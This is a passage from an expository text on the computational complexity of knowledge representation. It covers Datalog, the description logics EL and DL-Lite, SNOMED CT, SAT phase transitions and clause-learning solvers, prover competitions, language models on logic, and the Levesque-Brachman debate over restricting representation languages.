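For every other list, satisfiability is NP-complete. If the KB cannot state single letters as facts, there are two more easy cases, one where making every letter true always satisfies the KB and one where making every letter false does. The theorem is called a dichotomy because satisfiability is either in P or NP-complete for every list. This is unusual because Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

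All the forms a language allows must fit the same one of the four tractable cases. The KB about Ben's allergies, p ∨ q, p → r and q → r, has at most two literals per clause, so it belongs to a tractable language even though it contains an "or". Rules with two conditions, such as p ∧ q → r, are Horn clauses, which are also tractable. A language that allows both "p or q" and rules with two conditions fits none of the four cases, and its satisfiability problem is NP-complete.

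### Datalog, data complexity and combined complexity

Datalog extends Horn rules with predicates, variables and constants. It has no function symbols, so it cannot generate the endless terms that made entailment undecidable for the machine KBs. A hospital tracing an outbreak might use two rules:

- Contact(x, y) → Exposed(x, y)
- Exposed(x, y) ∧ Contact(y, z) → Exposed(x, z)

Suppose the data consist of Contact(ada, ben), Contact(ben, cara) and Contact(cara, dan). In the first round of forward chaining, each contact yields an exposure. The second round adds Exposed(ada, cara) and Exposed(ben, dan), and the third adds Exposed(ada, dan). The fourth adds nothing, so the program stops.

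With k people there are at most k² exposures to derive, and the longer rule has k³ ground instances. The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of people. The exponent depends on the rules, which raises the question of what should count as input. In 1982 Moshe Vardi distinguished two measures:

- *Data complexity* keeps the rules and the query fixed and measures how the time grows with the number of facts.
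- *Combined complexity* counts the rules, the query and the facts as input.

Datalog's data complexity is polynomial, but its combined complexity is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm handles all sets of rules in polynomial time. A binary counter shows how a few rules can generate exponentially many facts. With three digits, it starts from Count(0, 0, 0) and has three rules:

- Count(x, y, 0) → Count(x, y, 1)
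- Count(x, 0, 1) → Count(x, 1, 0)
- Count(0, 1, 1) → Count(1, 0, 0)

These rules derive all eight combinations in order. A counter with n digits needs n rules and derives 2ⁿ facts. The proof that Datalog is EXPTIME-hard uses such counters to number the steps and tape squares of a machine that runs for exponential time.

Data complexity is the more informative measure for a hospital with millions of records and a few dozen stable rules, but it is less useful if users constantly write new rules. Similarly, evaluating a first-order database query takes polynomial time when the query is fixed but is PSPACE-complete when the query is part of the input.

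### The description logic EL

Early description logics such as FL-minus were built around ALL. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) explains that researchers had chosen to read frame attributes as ALL restrictions, and that from the mid-1990s they mostly stopped looking for tractable description logics. Researchers resumed the search with EL, which uses SOME instead. Its classes are atoms, (AND C D), ⊤ (the class of everything) and (SOME r C), which requires an r-filler in C, as in ALC. A KB may contain general axioms, written C ⊑ D for "every C is a D".

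Brandt, in *Polynomial Time Reasoning in a Description Logic with Existential Restrictions, GCI Axioms*, gives a simplified medical example with four axioms and an inclusion between roles:

- Pericardium ⊑ (AND Tissue (SOME containedIn Heart))
- Pericarditis ⊑ (AND Inflammation (SOME hasLocation Pericardium))
- Inflammation ⊑ (AND Disease (SOME actsOn Tissue))
- (AND Disease (SOME hasLocation (SOME componentOf Heart))) ⊑ (AND HeartDisease (SOME hasState NeedsTreatment))
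- containedIn ⊑ componentOf

To classify a KB is to find every subsumption between its named classes. The program first splits long axioms into short ones. The first three axioms each become two, such as Pericarditis ⊑ Inflammation and Pericarditis ⊑ (SOME hasLocation Pericardium). The fourth needs three new names, HeartPart, InHeartPart and ToTreat:

- (SOME componentOf Heart) ⊑ HeartPart
- (SOME hasLocation HeartPart) ⊑ InHeartPart
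- (AND Disease InHeartPart) ⊑ HeartDisease
- (AND Disease InHeartPart) ⊑ ToTreat
- ToTreat ⊑ (SOME hasState NeedsTreatment)

The program then records its conclusions as subsumptions A ⊑ B and links A –r→ B. A link means that every A has an r-filler in B. The program starts with A ⊑ A and A ⊑ ⊤ for every name A, and applies five completion rules until none adds anything.

| Rule | If the program has recorded | and the KB contains | it adds |
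|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ⊑ B | B ⊑ C | A ⊑ C |
| 2 | A ⊑ B and A ⊑ C | (AND B C) ⊑ D | A ⊑ D |
| 3 | A ⊑ B | B ⊑ (SOME r C) | A –r→ C |
| 4 | A –r→ B and B ⊑ C | (SOME r C) ⊑ D | A ⊑ D |
| 5 | A –r→ B | r ⊑ s | A –s→ B |

The following steps classify pericarditis.

| Step | New conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pericardium –containedIn→ Heart | 3 |
| 2 | Pericardium –componentOf→ Heart | 5 |
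| 3 | Pericardium ⊑ HeartPart | 4 |
| 4 | Pericarditis ⊑ Inflammation | 1 |
| 5 | Pericarditis ⊑ Disease | 1 |
| 6 | Pericarditis –hasLocation→ Pericardium | 3 |
| 7 | Pericarditis ⊑ InHeartPart | 4 |
| 8 | Pericarditis ⊑ HeartDisease | 2 |
| 9 | Pericarditis ⊑ ToTreat | 2 |
| 10 | Pericarditis –hasState→ NeedsTreatment | 3 |

Pericarditis is therefore a heart disease that needs treatment, although no axiom contains both pericarditis and heart disease. The program also finds the remaining conclusions, such as Pericardium ⊑ Tissue.

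The procedure stops in polynomial time because it never removes a conclusion and has few to add. This KB has 12 names, counting ⊤, and five roles, so the program can record at most 144 subsumptions and 720 links.

If the program stops without recording A ⊑ B, its conclusions describe a countermodel with one object for each name. The object for A belongs to class B when the program has recorded A ⊑ B, and the links supply the role fillers. In the example, the object for Inflammation belongs to Disease but not to HeartDisease, so the KB does not entail that every inflammation is a heart disease.

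An algorithm can take exponential time even on a language with polynomial-time inference. Brandt's *Reasoning in ELH w.r.t. General Concept Inclusion Axioms* gives EL inputs on which the standard method for ALC can take exponentially many steps. That method rewrites each axiom as a disjunction, which introduces choices that the completion rules avoid.

### Why SOME is easier than ALL

EL's countermodels stay small because objects can share fillers. An axiom such as Pericarditis ⊑ (SOME hasLocation Pericardium) requires only that the filler belong to Pericardium. The same object can therefore be the filler wherever an axiom requires one in Pericardium, so a countermodel for n concept names needs only n objects.

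ALL passes requirements from an object to its fillers. What a filler must satisfy then depends on the whole combination of classes to which the object belongs, and n classes have 2ⁿ combinations. In ALC, a few short axioms can force a chain of objects that counts through all of them in binary, and AND and ALL are enough for a similar effect. For each digit, introduce the classes "zero" and "one", with digit 1 as the lowest. Axioms using only AND and ALL can state that the next-fillers of any object carry a number one higher than its own. For two digits, one of these axioms is

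(AND one₁ zero₂) ⊑ (ALL next (AND zero₁ one₂)).

ALL alone does not require fillers to exist, but the axiom (ALL next Done) ⊑ Done requires every object outside Done to have a next-filler that is also outside Done. If further axioms give every Start the number 0 and put every object with the highest number in Done, then every Start is in Done. Otherwise, a chain of objects outside Done, numbered upward from 0, would reach an object with the highest number, which must be in Done.

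Baader and colleagues proved that subsumption with AND, ALL and general axioms is EXPTIME-complete, and so as hard as in ALC. Baader's *Description Logics* compares the two languages for four kinds of knowledge base.

| KB | AND and ALL | AND and SOME (EL) |
|---|---|---|
| no definitions | polynomial | polynomial |
| definitions without cycles | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| definitions that may refer to themselves | PSPACE-complete | polynomial |
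| general axioms | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

EL remains tractable with several additions, including statements that two classes have no members in common, names for single objects, and transitive roles. Most other standard operators make subsumption EXPTIME-complete when the KB has general axioms. OR and NOT do so, and so does the ability to say that an object has at least two r-fillers, because it can imitate "or". To express "every C is a D or an E", an author can write three axioms with new classes A and B and a new role r:

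- C ⊑ (AND (SOME r A) (SOME r B))
- (AND C (SOME r (AND A B))) ⊑ D
- (AND C (AT-LEAST 2 r)) ⊑ E

Every C has a filler in A and a filler in B. If one filler is in both A and B, the C is a D. Otherwise, the C has two fillers and is an E.

EL is convex, which means that if a KB entails that every F is a C or a D, it also entails either that every F is a C or that every F is a D. A program reasoning in a convex language therefore never has to store an "or" without knowing which side holds. However, convexity does not guarantee tractability. Kurucz, Wolter and Zakharyaschev point out in *On P/NP Dichotomies for EL Subsumption under Relational Constraints* that EL with symmetric roles, which hold in both directions if they hold in one, is still convex, but subsumption becomes EXPTIME-complete.

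The reason is that symmetry makes ALL expressible again. Suppose "roommate" is symmetric and the KB contains (SOME roommate Infectious) ⊑ AtRisk. If Ada is infectious and Ben is her roommate, then Ada is Ben's roommate, so Ben is at risk. The axiom therefore implies Infectious ⊑ (ALL roommate AtRisk).

### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a terminology that hospitals use to code diagnoses, procedures and other clinical information. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* shows how the terminology defines its classes, which it calls concepts, by attributes and values. For instance, a laparoscopic emergency appendectomy is a procedure with the priority "emergency", the method "excision", the site "appendix structure" and the device "laparoscope". In EL, each attribute becomes a SOME restriction. An emergency procedure is any procedure with the priority "emergency", so a program can infer that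 this appendectomy is one. Someone searching patient records for emergency procedures will then find it without having to list every kind.

SNOMED CT changes monthly. According to NLM's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), the November 2026 version came out on October 30. Dublin Core's *SNOMED Clinical Terms* gives its size as over 350,000 concepts, and BioPortal reports about 903,000 relationships between concepts in the US edition. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) links to a toolkit that converts the terminology to OWL and classifies it.

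The completion rules derive all the subsumptions together, whereas checking every pair of 350,000 concepts separately would take more than 120 billion tests. In 2011 Yevgeny Kazakov, Markus Krötzsch and František Simančík reported that their program ELK, which applies such rules on several processor cores at once, could classify SNOMED CT in as little as five seconds.

SNOMED CT does not need all of EL's power. Haase and Lutz (2008) observe that SNOMED CT, like many other ontologies used in practice, corresponds to a set of definitions without cycles.

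### DL-Lite and the OWL 2 profiles

DL-Lite is a family of description logics for querying large databases. An axiom in the basic form of DL-Lite can state that one atomic class includes another, that two classes have no members in common, or that every member of a class has a filler for a given role. It can also state which class a role's fillers belong to, or which class the objects that have those fillers belong to.

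These axioms are so simple that a program can build them into the query. Suppose that every surgeon is a doctor, and that anyone who treats somebody is a doctor. A query for all doctors then becomes a query for everyone the database lists as a doctor or surgeon or records as treating somebody. An ordinary database system can answer the new query without access to the axioms. The rewritten query can be much longer than the original, but its length does not depend on the amount of data, so data complexity is polynomial.

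The full version of the web language OWL 2, called OWL 2 DL, is based on SROIQ. OWL 2 also has three restricted versions called profiles. OWL 2 EL extends EL, OWL 2 QL is based on DL-Lite, and OWL 2 RL allows only axioms that a program can process with Datalog-like rules. Each language is unable to express some ordinary facts.

| Language | Related OWL 2 profile | A fact it cannot state |
|---|---|---|
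| Database | none | Mathematics or History offers mat100. |
| Propositional Horn clauses | none | Ben is allergic to penicillin or to aspirin. |
| Datalog | RL | Every patient has a next of kin, whom the KB may not name. |
| EL | EL | If one patient is another's roommate, the second is also the first's roommate. |
| DL-Lite (basic form) | QL | Any patient who is both diabetic and pregnant is at high risk. |

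An author who combines the languages to express facts from several rows can lose polynomial-time inference. EL can state that every patient has a next of kin, and OWL 2 RL can state that all the roommates of an infectious patient are at risk. Inference takes polynomial time in each of these profiles, but it is EXPTIME-complete in a language that allows general axioms with AND, SOME and ALL.

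## Worst-case complexity compared with running times in practice

A proof that inference in a language is intractable concerns the hardest inputs. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program answers infinitely many propositional queries wrongly, because a programmer could correct a finite number of errors with a lookup table. For EXPTIME-hard languages, the same holds without any unproved assumption. Neither result shows which queries are difficult, how common they are, or how long the shortest one is.

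*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) reports that AI researchers still disagreed fundamentally about what to conclude from NP-hardness. Some argued that running times rise so steeply with input size that designers must give something up. Others thought the worst cases might hardly ever occur.

### Random formulas

Satisfiability seemed easy in practice in early experiments, where programs solved random formulas surprisingly quickly. However, some ways of generating formulas make them trivial. Suppose that each letter appears in a clause unnegated, appears negated or is left out, with probability 1/3 each. A given truth assignment makes the clause false only if it makes every literal in it false, which has probability (2/3)ⁿ for n letters. With 50 letters, this is less than two in a billion, so a randomly chosen assignment almost always satisfies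 a KB of 1,000 such clauses.

Mitchell and his co-authors looked for random formulas that were hard to test for satisfiability. They fixed the numbers of letters and clauses, put three different letters in every clause, and negated each letter with probability 1/2. They ran a version of the Davis-Putnam procedure, which gives a letter a value, fills in any values that this forces, and tries the opposite value if it meets a contradiction. On formulas with 20, 40 and 50 letters, they counted how often the procedure called itself. The count peaked at about 4.3 clauses per letter, where roughly half the formulas were satisfiable, and was much lower on either side.

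Counting satisfying assignments helps explain the pattern. A three-literal clause is false under 1/8 of all assignments, so a formula with n letters and m clauses has 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average.

| Clauses per letter | Clauses, for 50 letters | Average number of satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 billion |
| 4.3 | 215 | 380 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.000000007 |

With few clauses, many assignments satisfy the formula, so the search soon finds one. With many clauses, a few choices are enough to produce a contradiction, so the program abandons each branch early. Near the peak, few or no assignments satisfy the formula, and after a bad choice the program may make many more choices before it reaches a contradiction.

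The average number of satisfying assignments falls below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per letter, so almost all large formulas above that ratio are unsatisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas occurs at a lower ratio because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (1992) reports that this change becomes sharper as formulas grow. As the number of letters increases, the proportion of satisfiable formulas rises below 4.2 clauses per letter and falls above it.

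*On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes the same curve in later experiments, where difficulty rises steeply at the threshold and falls rapidly beyond it. But "easy" here describes formulas of a particular size. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, at any fixed ratio of at least 5.6, almost all random 3-SAT formulas need resolution proofs whose length is exponential in the number of letters. Raising the ratio slows this growth, but it remains exponential.

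Gent and Walsh (1994) also found regions of the problem space where problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. One problem had only 100 propositional variables, yet the search took more than 350 million branches.

### How clause-learning solvers work

Most formulas that people need to solve come from checking circuits and software, scheduling and similar tasks, and are not random. Modern solvers extend the Davis-Putnam procedure with clause learning. Armin Biere, who develops such solvers, counts GRASP (1997) and Chaff (2001) among the programs that established the method.

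Suppose that a KB contains these four clauses, along with many others:

1. ¬p ∨ q
2. ¬q ∨ ¬s ∨ t
3. ¬q ∨ ¬t ∨ u
4. ¬t ∨ ¬u

The solver chooses a value for one letter at a time. After each choice, it performs unit propagation, which means that whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, it makes the remaining literal true.

| Choice number | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p true | chosen |
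| 1 | q true | clause 1 |
| 2 | r true | chosen |
| 3 | s true | chosen |
| 3 | t true | clause 2 |
| 3 | u true | clause 3 |

Clause 4 is now false. The older procedure would undo the latest choice and try setting s to false. If that failed for some other reason, it would go back to r, set r to false, and then run into the same conflict between p and s, although r has nothing to do with that conflict.

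A clause-learning solver analyses the conflict instead. It resolves the false clause, ¬t ∨ ¬u, with clause 3, which had forced u, and gets ¬q ∨ ¬t. Only one letter in this clause, t, received its value after the third choice, so the solver stops resolving and adds the clause to the KB. It then undoes choices 3 and 2 together. Since q is still true, the new clause makes t false and clause 2 then makes s false, so the solver avoids this conflict whatever value r takes.

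Unit propagation works like forward chaining on Horn clauses and decides whether they are satisfiable without guessing the value of any variable. On other knowledge bases, it takes up most of a solver's time. Chaff reduced this time by watching only two literals in each clause, because a clause cannot force a value while two of its literals are not false.

### What the SAT Competition measures

According to the website of the SAT Competition (2026), a regular contest between solvers, many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago are now routine. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning sequential solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas (173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable) with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. In the parallel contest, MallobSat solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

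Industrial formulas can have millions of letters and clauses. Some in the 2025 contest were so large that programs had trouble reading them, and several runs crashed while allocating 20 gigabytes of memory. A truth table for even 300 letters would have 2^300 rows, far too many to check, so these results do not come from exhaustive search.

The 2026 figures illustrate how little extra hardware helps with the formulas that remain unsolved. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the research group behind Mallob, states that the sequential winner solved 276 formulas. Mallob solved 300 on 32 cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each. The larger machine had five times as much processor time available per formula and solved one more.

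These scores do not measure how often solvers succeed in ordinary use. Entrants supply many of the formulas, and SAT Competition asks each team for at least ten that the older solver MiniSat cannot solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour. This selection excludes the easy formulas that make up much everyday work and many that no solver can handle.

The contest also requires a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" to write out a proof, and the formula counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time. In 2025 the checkers had 45,000 seconds, nine times the solvers' limit. A satisfying assignment needs only one bit per propositional letter, but some of the proofs were large enough to cause memory problems.

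### Small formulas that remain hard

A clause-learning solver derives each new clause by resolution, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" yields a resolution proof. Haken's theorem on the pigeonhole principle therefore applies, however the solver chooses letters. With 13 patients and 12 beds, the KB has only 156 letters and 949 clauses, but solvers that rely on clause learning alone typically stall at around this size.

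Symmetry breaking avoids the obstacle. Renumbering the beds leaves the KB unchanged, so if any allocation exists, there is one with patient 1 in bed 1. The program can therefore add b(1, 1) to the KB without affecting satisfiability. This step goes beyond drawing inferences from the KB, because it also works for 12 patients and 12 beds, where the KB is satisfiable but does not entail b(1, 1). The other patients cannot use bed 1, so by the same argument the program can put patient 2 in bed 2, and so on. Once every bed is taken, unit propagation shows that the last patient has no bed.

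The 2026 sequential winner combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a program that finds symmetries and adds clauses of this kind. *Satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2026) reports that the program speeds up Kissat on competition formulas as well. A lower bound for one proof system thus pointed to a technique the system lacked.

### Reasoners for expressive description logics

In 1998 Ian Horrocks showed with his program FaCT that inference in an EXPTIME-hard description logic could be practical. FaCT classified a version of GALEN, a medical ontology with more than a thousand general axioms. Earlier programs of its kind could not finish classifying it.

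The difficulty lay in how those programs handled axioms. To enforce C ⊑ D, they required every object in the interpretation to belong to (OR (NOT C) D). With a thousand axioms, each object could face a thousand choices. FaCT rewrote axioms so that most of these choices never arose. Consider an axiom about wristbands:

(AND Patient (SOME allergy)) ⊑ Banded.

It is equivalent to

Patient ⊑ (OR (NOT (SOME allergy)) Banded).

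The program needs the second version only for objects already identified as patients, so it no longer has to make a choice for drugs, wards and beds. This technique is called absorption. FaCT also jumped back past irrelevant choices after a contradiction, much as SAT solvers do. Neither technique changes the worst case, because some sets of axioms leave all the choices in place.

Later researchers tested how often such axioms occur. In 2013 Rafael Gonçalves, Nicolas Matentzoglu, Bijan Parsia and Uli Sattler ran several reasoners on ontologies collected from the web and concluded that the reasoners were very robust "in collaboration", meaning that when one failed, another usually succeeded. A user with only one reasoner has no other to turn to when it fails. The sample may also make the reasoners look more robust than they are, since people have little reason to publish an ontology that their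 own tools cannot process. The 2015 OWL Reasoner Evaluation, a competition on naturally occurring ontologies, had 14 entrants and separate tracks for OWL 2 DL and the EL profile.

When a reasoner fails, the cause can be hard to see. Gonçalves, Parsia and Sattler reported in 2012 that a seemingly harmless edit could change classification from instantaneous to too slow to wait for. For some ontologies, they found small "hot spots", sets of axioms whose removal made the rest much easier to classify. The language's worst-case complexity class is the same before and after such an edit, so ontology authors cannot use it to predict the slowdown.

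### First-order provers

First-order provers have no upper bound on their worst-case running time, but they too answer many queries within seconds. Their main contest is CASC, whose thirty-first edition took place on 27 July 2026. Vampire, a resolution-based prover, won every division, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). In a run log from TPTP (2026), the problem library behind the contest, the time limit for a first-order problem is 180 seconds.

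TPTP's results for the previous contest, CASC-30 in 2025, separate the problems by their correct answers. The table gives the scores of Vampire 5.0.

| Problems | Proved | Shown satisfiable or not entailed | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 first-order theorems | 455 | – | 45 |
| 1,000 theorems from the Sledgehammer tool | 434 | – | 566 |
| 150 non-theorems in typed first-order logic | – | 110 | 40 |
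| 100 unsatisfiable Bernays-Schönfinkel problems | 96 | – | 4 |
| 100 satisfiable Bernays-Schönfinkel problems | – | 90 | 10 |

"No answer" covers runs that reached the time limit and runs in which the prover gave up. The organisers know the correct answer, but a user would not, and could not tell from this result whether a problem was one of the 45 unproved theorems or one of the 40 unrefuted non-theorems.

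A prover can justify a "no" by describing a countermodel or by outputting a saturation, which is a set of clauses that does not contain the empty clause and to which the prover's rules can add nothing new. Because the rules are complete, such a set must be satisfiable. The purity principle ends a search early for similar reasons.

The Bernays-Schönfinkel problems belong to a decidable fragment, so a program with unlimited time could settle all 200. Vampire left 14 unanswered. Its score of 93 per cent is close to the 91 per cent it achieved on theorems of first-order logic, which is undecidable. Decidability made little difference to these two scores within a fixed time limit, although the problems are too dissimilar for a precise comparison.

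Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, remarks that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly, so a longer time limit would probably add few answers. Vampire, for example, needed an average of 6.6 seconds for the first-order theorems it proved and 1.3 seconds for the non-theorems it refuted.

As with SAT, the choice of problems affects the scores. According to Sutcliffe, each problem has a difficulty rating from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved), and the contest normally uses problems rated between 0.21 and 0.99. The non-theorems in the contest are therefore mostly ones that some program has already refuted. If a sentence has only infinite countermodels and no known method can find them, it is unlikely to appear.

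The problems in the Equational Theories Project were not selected for difficulty. Its participants took 4,694 short equations about a single two-place operation and determined, for each of the roughly 22 million ordered pairs, whether the first equation implies the second. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, found that Vampire could prove all the true implications and refute the vast majority of the false ones. Some of the false implications hold in all finite structures and fail only in infinite ones, so a search through finite interpretations can never refute them.

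### Language models on logical inference

A language model can answer a query without following any proof procedure, so neither soundness nor completeness is guaranteed. In 2025, Anjiang Wei and colleagues tested language models on SATBench, a set of 2,100 puzzles that they generated from propositional formulas and rewrote as stories. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 65.0 per cent of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

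If a model outputs "satisfiable" with an assignment, a program can quickly check the assignment, but checking an output of "unsatisfiable" without a proof means solving the problem again, however good the model is.

A designer can avoid relying on a language model's inference by combining the model with a solver. In Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023, a language model translates the question into a formal language and a solver finds the answer. If the solver returns an error, the model uses the error message to try the translation again. Across five sets of reasoning problems, Logic-LM improved on the model's direct answers by 39.2 per cent on average, and on its answers with step-by-step reasoning by 18.4 per cent.

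The solver guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the translated sentences. If the model translates "Ben is allergic to penicillin or to aspirin" with ∧ instead of ∨, the solver will correctly derive from the translation that he is allergic to aspirin, without reporting an error.

### Proofs found by AI

The model can write formal proofs of mathematical theorems itself. For example, the AI agents that worked on P versus NP in November 2026 produced computer-checked proofs of 457 lemmas.

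Church and Turing's theorem that first-order validity is undecidable does not prevent a person or a model from finding a proof of a particular theorem. The proof is a certificate for "yes", so checking it does not depend on how it was found. Proof checkers such as Lean use logics richer than first-order logic, but their proofs are also finite texts that a program can check, so the set of their theorems is semi-decidable.

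A formal proof in a stronger system can also justify a particular "no" by showing that a KB does not entail a query. If a program can list a system's axioms and all the system's theorems are true, the system cannot prove this for every query that is not entailed. If it could, a program could recognise all such queries by listing the system's proofs, which is impossible.

A search that ends without a proof leaves the question open, whoever conducts it. The agents' failure to settle P versus NP itself is compatible with either answer, and it doesn't rule out that they would have found a proof a day later.

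## Should a knowledge representation language be restricted? The argument and its critics

Provers and solvers answer many hard queries within seconds, but no theorem guarantees that they will answer the next one. Whether a designer should restrict the language to obtain such a guarantee depends on what other programs need from a representation system. In 1985 Levesque and Brachman gave an argument for restriction that rests on four premises:

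1. A representation system is a utility. Other programs call it as a subroutine and cannot inspect or steer its reasoning.
2. Its job is to determine what is implicit in the KB, so its answers must be correct and complete.
3. The calling program must be able to count on an answer in bounded time, even in the worst case.
4. No program can do all this for full first-order logic, and none can do it in polynomial time even for propositional logic, unless P = NP.

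The conclusion is that designers should restrict what authors can write. The fourth premise is a theorem, so the dispute is about the other three and what would be lost by restricting the language.

Levesque and Brachman accept that some users can do without a time limit. A mathematician with an open problem may be happy to let a prover run for months and then redirect it. They contrast this with a robot that needs to know whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. If the call to the representation system gets stuck on a logically difficult but minor subgoal, the robot stands still until a person intervenes. The robot might do well on average, but they point out that nobody can say what an average query looks like.

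Levesque and Brachman describe two obvious ways to keep the full language and call both pseudo-solutions. One is to build faster provers, with better search methods or parallel hardware, which helps with many queries but guarantees nothing. The other is to stop the prover after a fixed time and report "unknown", so that the robot always gets a reply. They write that "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". A mistaken "unknown" does less harm than a mistaken "yes", but "unknown" no longer means that the KB leaves the query open, so nobody can specify the replies without describing the prover.

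They then admit that restriction is also a pseudo-solution, since a real one is provably impossible. They prefer restriction because the system can still compute exactly what the KB entails. They also concede that a system that acquires its knowledge piece by piece may need full first-order logic, and they decline to call any one language the best.

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, attack a stronger version of the argument that requires a general-purpose system to be fast enough for the most critical applications. They take this requirement from a later version of the 1985 paper, which originally relied on the robot instead. Most of their objections apply to both versions of the argument. They draw on experience with NIKL, a descendant of KL-ONE with a restricted language for defining classes.

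### Ordinary concepts that restricted languages cannot define

Doyle and Patil list dozens of familiar concepts that take one line to define in logic but cannot be defined in NIKL or related languages.

| Concept | Definition | What the language lacks |
|---|---|---|
| legally employable person (in the US) | someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant | "or" |
| essential hypertension | high blood pressure that is not due to any of the known causes | "not" |
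| person at risk of infection | someone in contact with a person who is infected or at risk | definitions that refer to themselves |
| redhead | a person whose hair colour is red | a way to name one particular filler |
| progressive tax schedule | one whose rate does not fall as income rises | comparisons between ordered sets |

A defender of restriction can answer that this list counts against particular languages, and that later tractable languages do better. OWL 2 EL can name a particular filler, so it can define "redhead". It also handles half of some other definitions. Two axioms are enough to recognise employable people:

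- (AND EmployableAge Citizen) ⊑ LegallyEmployable
- (AND EmployableAge LegalImmigrant) ⊑ LegallyEmployable

They leave out the converse, that an employable person who is not a citizen must be a legal immigrant, which requires "or". The same is true of the rule about infection. A program that only sorts people into categories may need only the half they do state. EL still cannot express essential hypertension, because it cannot conclude anything from the absence of a known cause, and most description logics, tractable or not, cannot express tax schedules.

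When a language cannot express something its users need, they work around the gap. Doyle and Patil describe two medical programs, XPLAIN, which explained digitalis therapy, and ABEL, which explained disorders of the body's acids and electrolytes. The original versions used the same notion of cause, and their knowledge bases were similar enough that both used the same program to generate English text. NIKL could not express that notion, so when developers rebuilt the two systems in NIKL, they invented different encodings outside the language, and the knowledge bases were no longer compatible. Another group found such workarounds so burdensome that it designed a more expressive language.

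These costs are real, but a system can restrict inference without restricting notation. The OWL 2 profiles are parts of one language. Two hospitals can exchange an ontology written in full OWL 2 even if one of them uses a reasoner that processes only the EL axioms. That hospital gives up completeness for the other axioms, as Doyle and Patil recommend.

### Primitive concepts and contingent facts

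A class that an author cannot define has to enter the KB as a *primitive*, a name with at most some necessary conditions. A program can never infer that something belongs under a primitive class. For example, if "cat" is primitive and "black cat" means a cat that is black, a description that lists blackness and every property of cats will still not count as a black cat unless it explicitly includes "cat". According to Doyle and Patil, fewer than a third of the concepts in the NIKL version of ABEL were classifiable. If so, designers had severely limited what the language could express to speed up classification, which applied to only a minority of the concepts.

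The figure is less damaging than it looks, because it combines two kinds of primitive. Some of ABEL's concepts had definitions that NIKL could not express. Others were natural kinds, such as "cat", for which nobody has a definition in any language. A richer language would help define only the first kind, and Doyle and Patil do not say how many of those there were.

They also object to a companion rule that required these systems to keep definitions separate from facts and to classify by definitions alone. For example, a treatable disease is defined as one that has a treatment. Acute glomerulonephritis, a kidney disease, has a treatment, but that is a medical discovery, not part of the disease's definition. A program that uses only definitions therefore fails to classify it as treatable.

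Later designers sided with the critics on this point. In a language with general axioms, an author can write AcuteGlomerulonephritis ⊑ (SOME treatment ⊤) even if it is not part of a definition, and the program will use it for classification. Inference in EL stays polynomial with such axioms, so this objection does not apply to every restricted language.

### Whether the worst case is the right measure

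Doyle and Patil argue that the robot need not wait for the representation system as it would for a subroutine. The system could run as a separate process, which the robot could interrupt whenever it needed to act, much as a computer user presses an "abort" key. Interrupting the system keeps the robot from standing still but doesn't tell it where its umbrella is, so this works only if the robot can act sensibly without the answer.

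Their objection to the third premise is more fundamental. They argue that nobody can choose a design by running time alone, without considering how useful the answers are. They hold that the proper measure is expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. They also reject average running time as a measure, comparing its use to building bicycles for a person of average height when the customers are tall adults and small children.

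Invented figures show how the calculation could favour either side. Suppose that an author can express 60 per cent of the robot's questions in a restricted language, and that the system answers all of these promptly. A system for the full language answers 95 per cent promptly, and the robot has to interrupt it on the other 5 per cent. If a prompt answer gains 1 point and an interruption loses c points, the restricted system averages 0.6 points per question and the full one averages 0.95 − 0.05c. The full language is better unless an interruption does more than seven times as much harm as a prompt answer does good. An interruption is probably not that harmful for a robot deciding about an umbrella, but it might be for a system that controls a ventilator.

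Such figures are hard to obtain before anyone has used the system. Doyle and Patil admit this and suggest that a program might learn them from experience. They also cite Goldberg's proof that satisfiability takes polynomial time on average, but almost any truth assignment satisfies the kind of random formulas he used, so the result is little evidence about real queries. A worst-case bound requires no such data. It also covers small edits to an ontology that suddenly make classification too slow to wait for, which past average times do not predict.

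However, inference that runs in polynomial time can still take too long. Doyle and Patil observe that a broadly intelligent system would have a very large KB, for which even linear time might be too slow. The third premise therefore supports restriction only if the designer also knows the exponent and roughly how large the KB will be.

Krypton, which Brachman and Levesque helped to design, did not satisfy the premise. It kept definitions in a restricted language but stored facts in full first-order logic, and most queries depend on both. Doyle and Patil infer that such a system cannot answer some queries promptly, no matter how fast the part that handles definitions is.

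### The case for full first-order logic

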